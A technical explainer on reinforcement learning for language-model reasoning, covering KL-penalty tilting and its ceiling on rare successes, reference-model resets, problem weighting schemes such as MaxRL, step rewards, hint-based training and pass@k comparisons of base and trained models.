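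### How training code computes the penalty

Many implementations estimate the KL divergence with the expression

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref / π.

The penalty's average over samples from π is exactly KL(π‖π_ref), but the usual update follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the penalty contributes β(ρ − 1) to the coefficient of each sampled token's log-probability gradient. Averaging this contribution to the update over the tokens that the model might sample gives the gradient of −β · KL(π_ref‖π).

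The difference is large when success depends on a single very unlikely token. The reversed divergence is an average over the base model's samples, which almost never include that token, so making it common adds little to the penalty. The ceiling therefore does not apply, and the optimal success probability stays near 1 − β as c approaches zero. With c = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.072, this is 93%, compared with 50% for the tilted distribution.

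The advantage disappears when success is rare because it takes many moderately likely steps. For the 20-step problem with a 50% chance at each step, c is again about 10⁻⁶. Setting the average update to zero at every step gives a success rate of about 32% at β = 0.072, compared with 50% for exact tilting. These figures are for a plain 0/1 reward with fresh samples for each update. Implementations that subtract β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward itself, as in the objective that Kruszewski and colleagues describe, do follow the gradient of the intended divergence.

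### Replacing the reference model

Suppose that training reaches the tilted distribution exactly, and the developer then makes the resulting model the new reference. A second round multiplies by the same exponential again. After n rounds,

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β),

so each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. The final model is the same as after a single round with penalty strength β/n.

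For c = 10⁻⁹ and β = 0.1, the success probability is 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and 99.99% after three. Finding a success takes a billion samples on average from the base model, about 45,000 after one round and about three after two. But if the first round produces no success, the new reference is no better at the problem than the old one, unless training on other problems has helped.

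In practice, training rounds do not fully converge, so replacing the reference can have a different effect from weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two in training with a neural reward model. One method replaced the reference after each round, while the other kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which would give the same optimum if every round converged. The decreasing schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than replacing the reference. The paper attributes this to the new reference holding the model near the good responses found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the old reference does not do.

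NVIDIA replaced the reference because training had stalled. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. This is surprising at β = 0.0001, where a divergence of 1,000 nats adds only 0.1 to the loss. The estimator may partly explain why the penalty grew so large. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 10⁻⁶, then ρ is 500,000, and sampling that token once contributes a penalty of 50.

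*Scaling Up RL* divides the training into eight runs. Towards the end of the first, training became unstable and validation scores fell. NVIDIA then replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, cleared the optimizer's stored state and continued with the same settings, and the scores began to rise again. It repeated such resets in later runs when scores fell or levelled off. Between runs, NVIDIA also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to end, raised the group size from 16 to 32 and finally doubled the token limit to about 16,000. Over the whole process, average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Because of the other changes, these gains do not measure the effect of the resets alone.

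Resetting the reference also removes some of the penalty's protection against forgetting. If the model has lost an ability or a rare method before the reset, the new reference lacks it too, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards it.

### Training without a penalty

With β = 0, training has no tilted distribution to approach, so its end point depends on the starting point, the learning rate, the number of steps and the samples. Clipping slows the change in token probabilities. NVIDIA's upper threshold removed the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 40% within a round. At 40% per round, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would need about 41 rounds to become almost certain. Clipping applies to each round separately, so it does not keep the model near the base model over many rounds. Even within a round, a token's probability can rise past the threshold, because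 updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

Similarly, the penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* uses the model that sampled the latest traces as its reference, so β = 0.04 limits how fast the model changes, not how much it can change in total. Even so, GRPO's error rose during training when β was 0 in experiments that trained models from scratch and rewarded only the final outcome.

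An experiment in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* also suggests that β affects training even when the ceiling is too high to matter. Three runs of Qwen3-8B used different reward gaps and penalty strengths, which gave exponents of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Even the smallest allows a multiplier of about 10⁸⁷, so exact tilting would solve practically every problem in all three. But in practice, runs with larger exponents levelled off earlier, and those with smaller exponents learned more slowly and had lower final accuracy. In the algorithm used, larger rewards also make each update larger, so part of this effect resembles that of a higher learning rate.

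### Giving hard problems more weight

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight training gives to each problem. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) writes the update for a problem as a weight times a direction. The direction is the average gradient of the correct traces minus that of the incorrect ones, and the weight depends on ρ̂, the share of correct traces in the group. The table compares several methods for groups of 16. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Heckel and colleagues proposed the last three methods.

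| Method | Weight | 1 correct | 8 correct | 15 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (up to a constant) | ρ̂(1 − ρ̂) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| GRPO | √(ρ̂(1 − ρ̂)) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plateau-R | 0.5 for ρ̂ below 0.5, then as GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Linear-R | 1 − ρ̂ | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, which it initially solved about 2.5% of the time. All the methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R then levelled off at about 74%, while Linear-R and Plateau-R reached about 80%. Uniform-R gives hard problems more weight than Plateau-R does, but it also gives full weight to easy ones. Its lower score suggests that the balance between hard and easy problems matters more than the weight on hard problems.

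Asymmetric weights also helped on GSM8K with a base model that started below 2%. They made no meaningful difference for two supervised fine-tuned models that started at 30% and 40%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having many problems with low but measurable success rates.

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive almost the same method as Linear-R in a different way. They maximise the average of log p over problems instead of the average of p. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, a problem with a 1% success rate gets a hundred times the weight it would have under expected reward. Like Linear-R, their algorithm, MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each trace's reward and divides by that mean. The two methods differ only when every trace in a group fails, in which case Linear-R gives each trace a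 score of −1 and MaxRL skips the group. Tajwar and colleagues found that skipping works better.

The logarithm changes the ideal solution as well. If training maximises some increasing function F of the success probability, minus the usual KL penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives

odds of success = exp(F′(p)/β) · c / (1 − c),

where F′(p) is the slope of F at the optimum. The slope is 1 for expected reward, which gives the original formula. For GRPO it is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which matches Mroueh's result without ε, and for the logarithm it is 1/p. With c = 10⁻⁹ and β = 0.1, the optimum under the logarithm succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 0.002% under expected reward. Since 1/p has no upper limit, there is no fixed ceiling.

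A finite group brings a limit back. Tajwar and colleagues show that averaging the gradients of the correct traces in a group of N follows, on average, the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N.

As N grows, this gradient approaches that of log p. For finite N, the slope of the sum is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is at most N. With 16 traces, the largest exponent is therefore 16/β, compared with about 4.1/β for GRPO. At p = 10⁻⁴, the slope is about 16, compared with 10,000 for log p. Larger groups therefore give rare successes more weight and also make the estimate less noisy.

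The MaxRL experiments covered a wide range of tasks. In one, a network with 3 million parameters learned to find paths through mazes by training on a million different ones. MaxRL with 4 traces per maze outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. In another, a model with 360 million parameters trained for 50 passes through GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first, but MaxRL overtook them in pass@1 after about 30 passes and lost much less pass@k.

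Tajwar and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons, with similar or higher pass@1. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

*Reward Budgeting* uses a similar weighting. It divides a fixed total reward among the correct traces in a group, so each of k correct traces gets a share proportional to 1/k. The largest reported gains over existing methods were 12.5 percentage points on one competition benchmark and 10 on two others.

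### Why a small penalty can reduce variety

The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β goes to 0, so a smaller penalty might seem to bring training closer to a model that always succeeds and keeps its variety. Dymetman argues that the opposite can happen if the network cannot represent the filtered model. For any two policies A and B,

J(B) − J(A) = (B's success rate − A's) − β · (B's divergence from the base model − A's).

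As β shrinks, even a small advantage in success outweighs a large difference in divergence.

Dymetman's example of this has five possible outputs, three of them correct. Policy A succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in the same proportions as the filtered model. Policy B succeeds 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one output. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so B has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both at a sufficiently small β, but training cannot reach it if the network cannot represent it.

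A language model can easily concentrate on one answer, because it only has to make one token likely at each position. To reproduce the filtered model, it must assign the right probabilities at every point where correct solutions branch, and these can depend on whether a choice still allows a correct ending much later. Dymetman presents the resulting tendency towards concentration as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

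In his experiment with three-token sequences, where the policy cannot use the first token to choose the last, the concentration grew as β fell. The sequence 0, 0, 0 had 37% of the probability at β = 0.5, 63% at β = 0.2, 97% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.2, nearly all the rest went to 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token.

The same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman measures closeness by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The concentrated policy was about 0.67 from the filtered model, and the closest policy he found was 0.37 from it. In this family, however, keeping more variety greatly lowered the success rate. The policy that minimised the KL divergence of the filtered model from the policy succeeded only 39% of the time, barely more than the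 base model's 35%.

Even when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Strong early reward pressure drove the policy towards a single answer before it could get near the optimum. Starting from a solution obtained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Gradually reducing the penalty may therefore preserve more variety than using a small penalty from the start, although this experiment had only 27 possible sequences.

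### Training towards the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues train a policy towards the filtered model with α-DPG, which changes how training measures the distance between the two. The KL divergence of the policy from the filtered model is infinite if the policy can produce an incorrect trace, because the filtered model gives such traces zero probability. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is finite and penalises the policy for giving correct traces too little probability. α-DPG uses a family of divergences that runs from this second one at α = 0 towards the first as α approaches 1.

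In place of the verifier's reward, a trace y earns

(p\*(y) / π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

where p\* is the filtered model and π the current policy. An incorrect trace always earns −1. At α = 0, a correct trace earns more the further its probability has fallen below its share in the filtered model. Near α = 1, the exponent is close to zero and all correct traces earn almost the same, as in ordinary training without a penalty. To calculate p\*(y), the algorithm divides the base model's probability of a correct trace by an estimate of c, which it obtains from the traces already sampled for the problem.

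Kruszewski and colleagues use two safeguards that limit how much this reward can raise the probability of very rare solutions. They cap the reward at 10, because a few very large values would make training unstable, and they never let the estimate of c fall below 10⁻⁴.

The experiments tested the method on theorem proving in Lean with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each run had 200 training steps with four traces per problem, and the test set had 200 other problems.

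| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The GRPO runs in this table did not divide by the standard deviation. At α = 0.96, the new method nearly matched the pass@1 of GRPO without a penalty and solved ten more of the 200 problems within 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, it solved only four more problems than the base model. The comparison covers one task and one base model, so it does not show whether the same values of α would work for long reasoning in ordinary language.

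The run with β = 0.1 also allows a rough check of the tilting formula. The base model solved 86.5% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. Exact tilting at this β raises a success probability of 1/256 to 98.9%, so it should bring pass@1 to about 85%. GRPO reached 60.7%. Imperfect transfer could explain the gap, because the test problems were new to the model, and so could incomplete optimisation, because training sampled only about ten traces for each training problem. Removing the penalty raised pass@1 by another nine points, although the ceiling at β = 0.1 was already high enough for nearly all of these problems. In this experiment, the penalty seems to have hindered training while the model was still well below the ceiling.

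## Rewarding or supplying parts of a solution

In all the methods so far, the reward depends only on the finished trace, so a model that gets only the last of 20 steps wrong receives the same reward as one that goes wrong at the first. A developer can instead reward individual steps, or give the model part of a solution and ask for the rest. Both can make a rare success much easier to find, but they do not always raise the limit on how far tilting can increase its probability.

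### How one final reward is divided among the tokens

The tilted distribution covers whole traces, but a model writes one token at a time. The rule that gave the ideal probability of each step in the 20-step problem also holds for single tokens:

π_tilt(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · Z(prefix + token) / Z(prefix).

As before, Z(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations. It equals Z for the empty prefix and exp(r/β) for a finished trace. The *soft value function*, β · log Z(prefix), expresses a prefix's expected success in units of reward. Tilting multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of Z after the token to Z before it. When these ratios are multiplied along a trace, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, leaving exp(r/β) / Z, the multiplier of the whole trace. The logarithms of the token multipliers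 therefore add up to at most R_max/β, however many tokens there are.

In the 20-step problem, with a 50% chance at each step and β = 0.072, no step becomes more than twice as likely, but the increases over all 20 steps multiply to a factor of about 524,000.

This difference affects how many draws sampling takes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to sample from the tilted distribution without training. Accepting or rejecting complete traces, as described earlier, takes a number of draws proportional to the largest multiplier of any trace. Accepting or rejecting each step as it is generated takes a number proportional to the largest multiplier of any step, times the number of steps. In the example, the second method takes at most about 40 proposed steps instead of 524,000 traces.

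The method that needs less computation requires knowing Z for every prefix, and estimating Z again requires finding rare correct continuations. At the start of the 20-step problem, Z is 2 because it is an average in which one continuation in a million has a weight of about a million and nearly all the others have a weight of 1. An estimate from a thousand continuations would almost certainly be 1, both before and after a correct step, so it would not help choose the next step.

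Small errors in the estimates can also accumulate. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a base model picks among three tokens at random, and a response is valid if it never contains the third. Suppose the estimated value is 5% too high after each use of the first token. The sampler then picks that token 51.2% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 tokens, it appears about 122 times too often, while the standard deviation from random variation is about 50. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler that sometimes deletes its last step and tries again, and prove that for a broad class of errors this prevents the damage from growing with length.

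### Paying for each step

Now suppose that each of k steps can earn a reward of up to ρ. The largest total is kρ, so the ceiling becomes exp(kρ/β) and grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the base model takes each step correctly with probability s, its success probability s^k shrinks exponentially. The product of the two is

(s · exp(ρ/β))^k,

which does not shrink with length if ρ/β is at least ln(1/s). For s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a reward of about 0.07 per step is enough.

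How close the ideal solution comes to the ceiling depends on when the steps earn their reward. The table compares four schemes for s = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The last three have the same ceiling because the largest total reward in each is 0.1 per step.

| Reward | Ideal success, 20 steps | Ideal success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct final result | 2% | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.1 for each correct step, even after a mistake | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
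| 0.1 for each correct step until the first mistake | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.1k for a correct final result | 99.8% | above 99.99% |

When steps earn rewards even after a mistake, tilting treats each one separately. The ideal solution takes each step correctly 73% of the time, and the chance of getting them all right still falls exponentially. When a mistake ends all further reward, an early step is worth more because later rewards depend on it. With n steps left and no mistake so far, the average of exp(future reward/β) satisfies

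Z_n = (1 − s) + x · Z_{n−1}, where x = s · exp(ρ/β) and Z₀ = 1.

The ideal success rate is x^k / Z_k. If x is above 1, the rate approaches (x − 1)/(x − s) as chains get longer, which is about 42% here, instead of approaching zero.

A single large reward at the end does better than either scheme, because a partly correct trace earns nothing. Dividing a fixed reward among the steps can reduce the ideal success rate. If each of 20 correct steps earns 0.05, regardless of earlier mistakes, the rate at β = 0.1 falls from 2% with a final reward of 1 to 0.008%, although the ceiling is the same. A developer who could reach the ideal solution would therefore not need step rewards, since a larger final reward or a smaller β would be enough. Step rewards help in practice because a model can earn them long before it first solves the whole problem.

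### Step rewards that leave the ceiling unchanged

A developer can also choose step rewards that leave the ideal solution unchanged. In potential-based shaping, each prefix gets a score, and the reward for each step is the change in score. Over a trace, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. If the final score is the verifier's reward, the total differs from the original reward only by a constant, which has no effect on the tilted distribution.

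One possible score is the base model's chance of success from the current prefix. In the 20-step problem, this chance starts at about one in a million, reaches 0.001 after ten correct steps and 0.5 after 19, and drops to zero at the first mistake. If a trace fails at step 13, its score rises slightly with each earlier step and falls at that one. But a correct first step raises the score by only about a millionth, and estimating such a small chance takes millions of continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh met this difficulty in their graph task, where scoring steps by their continuations produced no signal.

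A progress measure from outside the model can avoid that. Suppose the score rises by 0.05 with each correct step and returns to zero at the first mistake, so that a correct first step is rewarded immediately. All failed traces still total zero, so GRPO with one score per trace would learn nothing from them. An algorithm that scores each step separately could, although the ceiling and the ideal solution are the same as before.

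### Checking each token

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove how much step-by-step checks can help the search. They use the same setting in which rewards for complete answers could require a number of checks exponential in length, but add a *process reward*, which shows after every token whether the response so far matches the beginning of the correct one.

As before, the algorithm searches only when the current model's own attempt fails. It now builds the correct response from left to right, drawing tokens at each position from the same mixture of base-model and uniform samples until the check accepts one, up to a fixed number of attempts. It then trains the model on the result. Ignoring logarithms, the number of reward queries needed for an average error of ε is

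(H · m + 1/ε) / γ²,

where H is the length, γ is again the margin between correct and incorrect tokens, and m is about the number of attempts needed for one token. In the worst case m is the vocabulary size V, so the exponential V^H becomes H · V. For a length of 128 and 32 possible tokens, that replaces 10¹⁹³ with 4,096. A good base model lowers m further. What counts is the probability of the least likely correct token in a response, given a correct prefix. If that is at least 0.1 for nearly all prompts, m is about 10, even though a complete correct response could have a probability as low as 10⁻¹²⁸.

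In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the success probability on prompts where it had stayed near zero with final-answer rewards. Their theorem has no KL penalty, so it concerns the search for correct traces, not the limit on how far tilting can raise their probability. It also assumes a perfect check of every prefix. A formal proof checker comes fairly close to this for some kinds of proof, but ordinary mathematical reasoning has many valid first steps, some of which don't lead to a solution.

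Foster and colleagues obtain a similar improvement using rewards only for complete responses. They replace the coverage coefficient, the largest multiplier of any trace, with *token-level coverage*, the largest multiplier of any token after any prefix. In the 20-step example, token-level coverage is 2, compared with a coverage coefficient of 524,000. Their algorithm can return to any prefix and sample new continuations from it. It learns the last token's probabilities first and works backwards, keeping a small set of informative prefixes for each position. The number of sampling calls is at most polynomial in the token-level coverage, the length, the number of features and the required accuracy.

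The result depends on the strong assumption that, at each position, the ideal solution's token probabilities equal the base model's times the exponential of a weighted sum of known features. A reward that is such a sum does not guarantee this, because the best next token also depends on everything that might follow. For a lock that opens for only one of 2^H binary codes, features that could describe the ideal solution for every possible code would have to distinguish exponentially many prefixes, and the bound would again be exponential in length. The improvement therefore requires problems in which the value of one prefix provides information about the value of others.

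### Learning the steps from the final answer

Ordinary training can sometimes learn individual steps without any of these aids. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which to use at each step. A verifier checks only the final result, and training raises the probability of the choices made in successful traces. For each skill at each step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

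probability of success if the model uses the skill / probability of success if it does not.

The expected change in the skill's score is proportional to 1 − 1/ratio, so training raises the score on average exactly when the ratio is above 1.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct skill's ratio is at least 1 + α and every other skill's ratio is below 1, and this stays true as the model improves. Apart from a logarithm, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps and with 1 + 1/α. It also rises quickly if the base model rarely chooses one of the correct skills.

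The theorem counts updates and assumes that every update has a full batch of successful traces. Finding those traces can take far longer than the updates themselves. The table shows three versions of a problem with 20 choices between a right and a wrong skill, for a base model that picks each skill half the time.

| Effect of a wrong choice | Success probability | Ratio for a right choice |
|---|---|---|
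| The answer is always wrong | 1 in a million | infinite |
| The chance of a correct answer halves | 0.3% | 2 |
| The answer is right half the time | 50% | 1.000002 |

In the first version, a single success reveals all 20 choices, but finding one takes a million samples. In the second, the favourable case, successes are fairly common and most contain more right choices than wrong ones. The third is the parity problem, where the model must discover which bits of a string to multiply together. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time, so a single choice affects the success rate only if the other 19 are all correct. Successes are therefore common, but distinguishing a right choice from a wrong one would take hundreds of billions of samples.

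Training can also teach a model the wrong steps. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two digits. The answer 1, 1 is always correct. The answer 2, 2 is correct only if the prompt is 1, and all other answers are wrong. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each position. If the first digit is 1, the answer is correct with probability p, since the second must also be 1. If the first digit is 2, the answer is correct with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to give a correct answer only if p is above 1/3.

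Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training from a p above 1/3 leads to 100% success, while training from a p below 1/3 leads to the digits 2, 2 and a 50% success rate. The model chooses its digits without regard to the prompt, and in the second case an answer that works for only one prompt displaces the answer that works for both. The failure isn't due to difficulty finding successes or to a limit set by a KL penalty, since successes are common in both cases and there is no KL penalty.

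### Starting from part of a known solution

If somebody has already solved a problem, the developer can give the model the beginning of the solution. In the 20-step problem, a hint with the first ten steps leaves ten for the model, which succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Once the model has learned to finish reliably from there, an attempt without the hint only has to get the first ten steps right, which also happens about once in 1,000 attempts. The hint replaces a search of about a million samples with two of about a thousand each, provided that what the model learns with the hint carries over to attempts without it.

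In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They collected 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. For each problem, they tried several prefixes of a known solution and kept the shortest one that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contained only the problem, and the other half added the prefix and an instruction to study it and complete the solution. The model never trained on the prefix text.

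Qu and colleagues first tried several ways to increase exploration without hints. An entropy bonus made the model's outputs increasingly random, but the model didn't solve more problems. Loosening GRPO's clipping, so that rare correct traces could have a larger effect, also raised entropy and did no better. Optimising pass@k instead of average success reduced the number of problems solved, more so for larger k. None of these methods creates a reward when every attempt fails.

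Another idea was to mix easier problems into training, in the hope that the model would learn something from them that helped with the hard ones. The table shows the effect of this with and without hints during training. None of the tests included hints. HMMT is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
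| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy problems, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

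Without easy problems, hints raised pass@1 by only about two percentage points. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which suggests that many of the hard problems had success probabilities that were low but high enough for ordinary training to work. A problem that the model failed 128 times could still have c as high as 2.3%, and the untrained model could solve some of the hard problems, with a pass@16 of 7.4%. The results are therefore weak evidence about problems with c = 10⁻⁶. Hints made much more difference to pass@16, and to pass@1 when the training set also contained easy problems.

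Imitating the human solutions did much worse than using their beginnings as hints. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between concise human solutions and the model's usual reasoning, in which it often checks its work and returns to earlier steps. They think these habits also help the benefits of hints carry over to attempts without hints, because when the model revisits the hint in its own words, it practises reasoning it could produce without the hint. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning any of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but had a lower pass@32 without them, as the explanation predicts.

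*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final answer, not a written solution. The method takes a failed trace and adjusts the vectors that represent its first 80%. Over ten optimisation steps, it makes the known answer more likely and the failed ending less likely, while keeping the vectors within the range spanned by real tokens. The model then writes a new ending. If its answer is correct, the method converts the vectors to the nearest tokens and adds the trace to the training data.

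With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method produced at least one correct trace for about 40% of the problems that 32 ordinary attempts had failed to solve. Training on such problems raised average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 46.7% to 53.5%, while GRPO with groups of 16 reached 50.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over the base model was less than one point. Because the optimisation uses the answer, it could produce traces that reach the answer without sound reasoning. When the restriction to real tokens was removed, the smaller model's pass@32 fell to 26.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the vectors encoding the answer directly.

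### Practice on other problems

The ceiling applies to tilting a problem's own distribution with that problem's own reward. A network can also improve at a problem by practising the same steps on other problems. For example, the base model solves one in eight problems that have only three steps of the same kind as those in the 20-step problem, so successes are easy to find. At β = 0.1, exact tilting of the short problems leaves each step wrong less than 0.02% of the time. If the network took every step of the long problem as reliably, it would solve that problem more than 99% of the time, compared with 2% under exact tilting of the long problem at the same β.

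This is consistent with the ceiling. Solving the long problem reliably requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, which at β = 0.1 incurs a penalty larger than the reward. But training on the short problems never samples the long one, so the training objective never includes that penalty. On a short problem, the divergence is only about 2.1 nats. The model also does not need to sample a correct solution to the long problem first, as Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment with small and large graphs showed.

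Qu and colleagues found that such transfer can be unreliable. In a small test, they trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. An easy problem with similar wording slightly sped up progress on the hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it considerably. They call this ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards at the expense of others. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a longer run in which the share of unsolved problems fell and then rose. After 150 steps, the model failed on some problems that the base model could solve. An update that makes the model more certain on easy problems can also make it less likely to try the approach that a hard one needs.

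The step model is also central to a disagreement about how much reinforcement learning can add. Some argue that even if training only makes existing skills more reliable, the gains compound. Making each of the 20 steps reliable turns a one-in-a-million success into a dependable ability, and tests on short problems would miss most of that gain. Others reply that these gains run out. Once every step that the base model could sometimes take has become reliable, longer chains of the same steps have little left to gain, and it is unclear how impressive the resulting abilities would be.

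Both sides are right about the arithmetic. Suppose that 19 of the 20 steps each have a 50% chance of being correct and the other has a chance of one in a billion. Perfecting the 19 makes success about 524,000 times more likely, but its probability is still only one in a billion. The two sides disagree about whether the rare step stays that rare. A model that has become reliable at the other steps explores different reasoning from the base model, and some of that reasoning may make the rare step more likely. If it does not, further practice on the other 19 steps cannot help.

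## What trained models gain and lose

Sampling the base model and the trained model many times on the same problems is one way to test whether training adds solutions. If the trained model leads at pass@1 but the base model solves more problems at pass@256, training has made some solutions more reliable and others harder to find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

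### Where the base model overtakes

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions trained by GRPO. They used six benchmarks, from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, and values of k from 1 to 1,024. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly likely under the base models, and concluded that current training does not take models beyond what the base model can do.

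For all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 remained well below the base model's pass@256. Neither the ceiling nor the difficulty of finding a success explains this gap. A problem that the base model solves within 256 attempts probably has a success probability c of at least 0.001 or so. At β = 0.1, exact tilting would raise 0.001 to 96%, and training could find successes on such a problem without an enormous number of samples.

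Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. Blind guessing would have a 64% chance of answering an AIME problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one sample with a correct answer and reasoning that another language model judges to be correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, outperformed its base model at every K up to 1,024.

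The objection has some force, but guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The base models also overtook the trained models in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem because a solution must pass a set of tests. The automatic judge adds further uncertainty. Wen and colleagues checked it by hand, but if it rejects valid but untidy reasoning, and base models write more reasoning of that kind, the comparison favours the trained model.

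Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of traces with sound reasoning, a the probability that such a trace reaches a correct answer, and b the same probability for the other traces. The average reward over all traces is pa + (1 − p)b, and the average for sound traces is higher by (1 − p)(a − b). If a is larger than b and the groups are large, sound traces therefore have a positive average advantage.

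However, this may not be enough when sound reasoning is rare. Suppose that p = 0.0001, a = 0.9 and b = 0.001, the chance of guessing an AIME answer at random. Unsound traces then produce about eleven times as many correct answers as sound ones. The filtered model would always answer correctly, but its reasoning would be sound only 8% of the time.

### Problems gained and lost

An average pass@k can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once within the sampling budget, and as lost if only the base model did. The budget was 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem for mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for the other tasks in this table.

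| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

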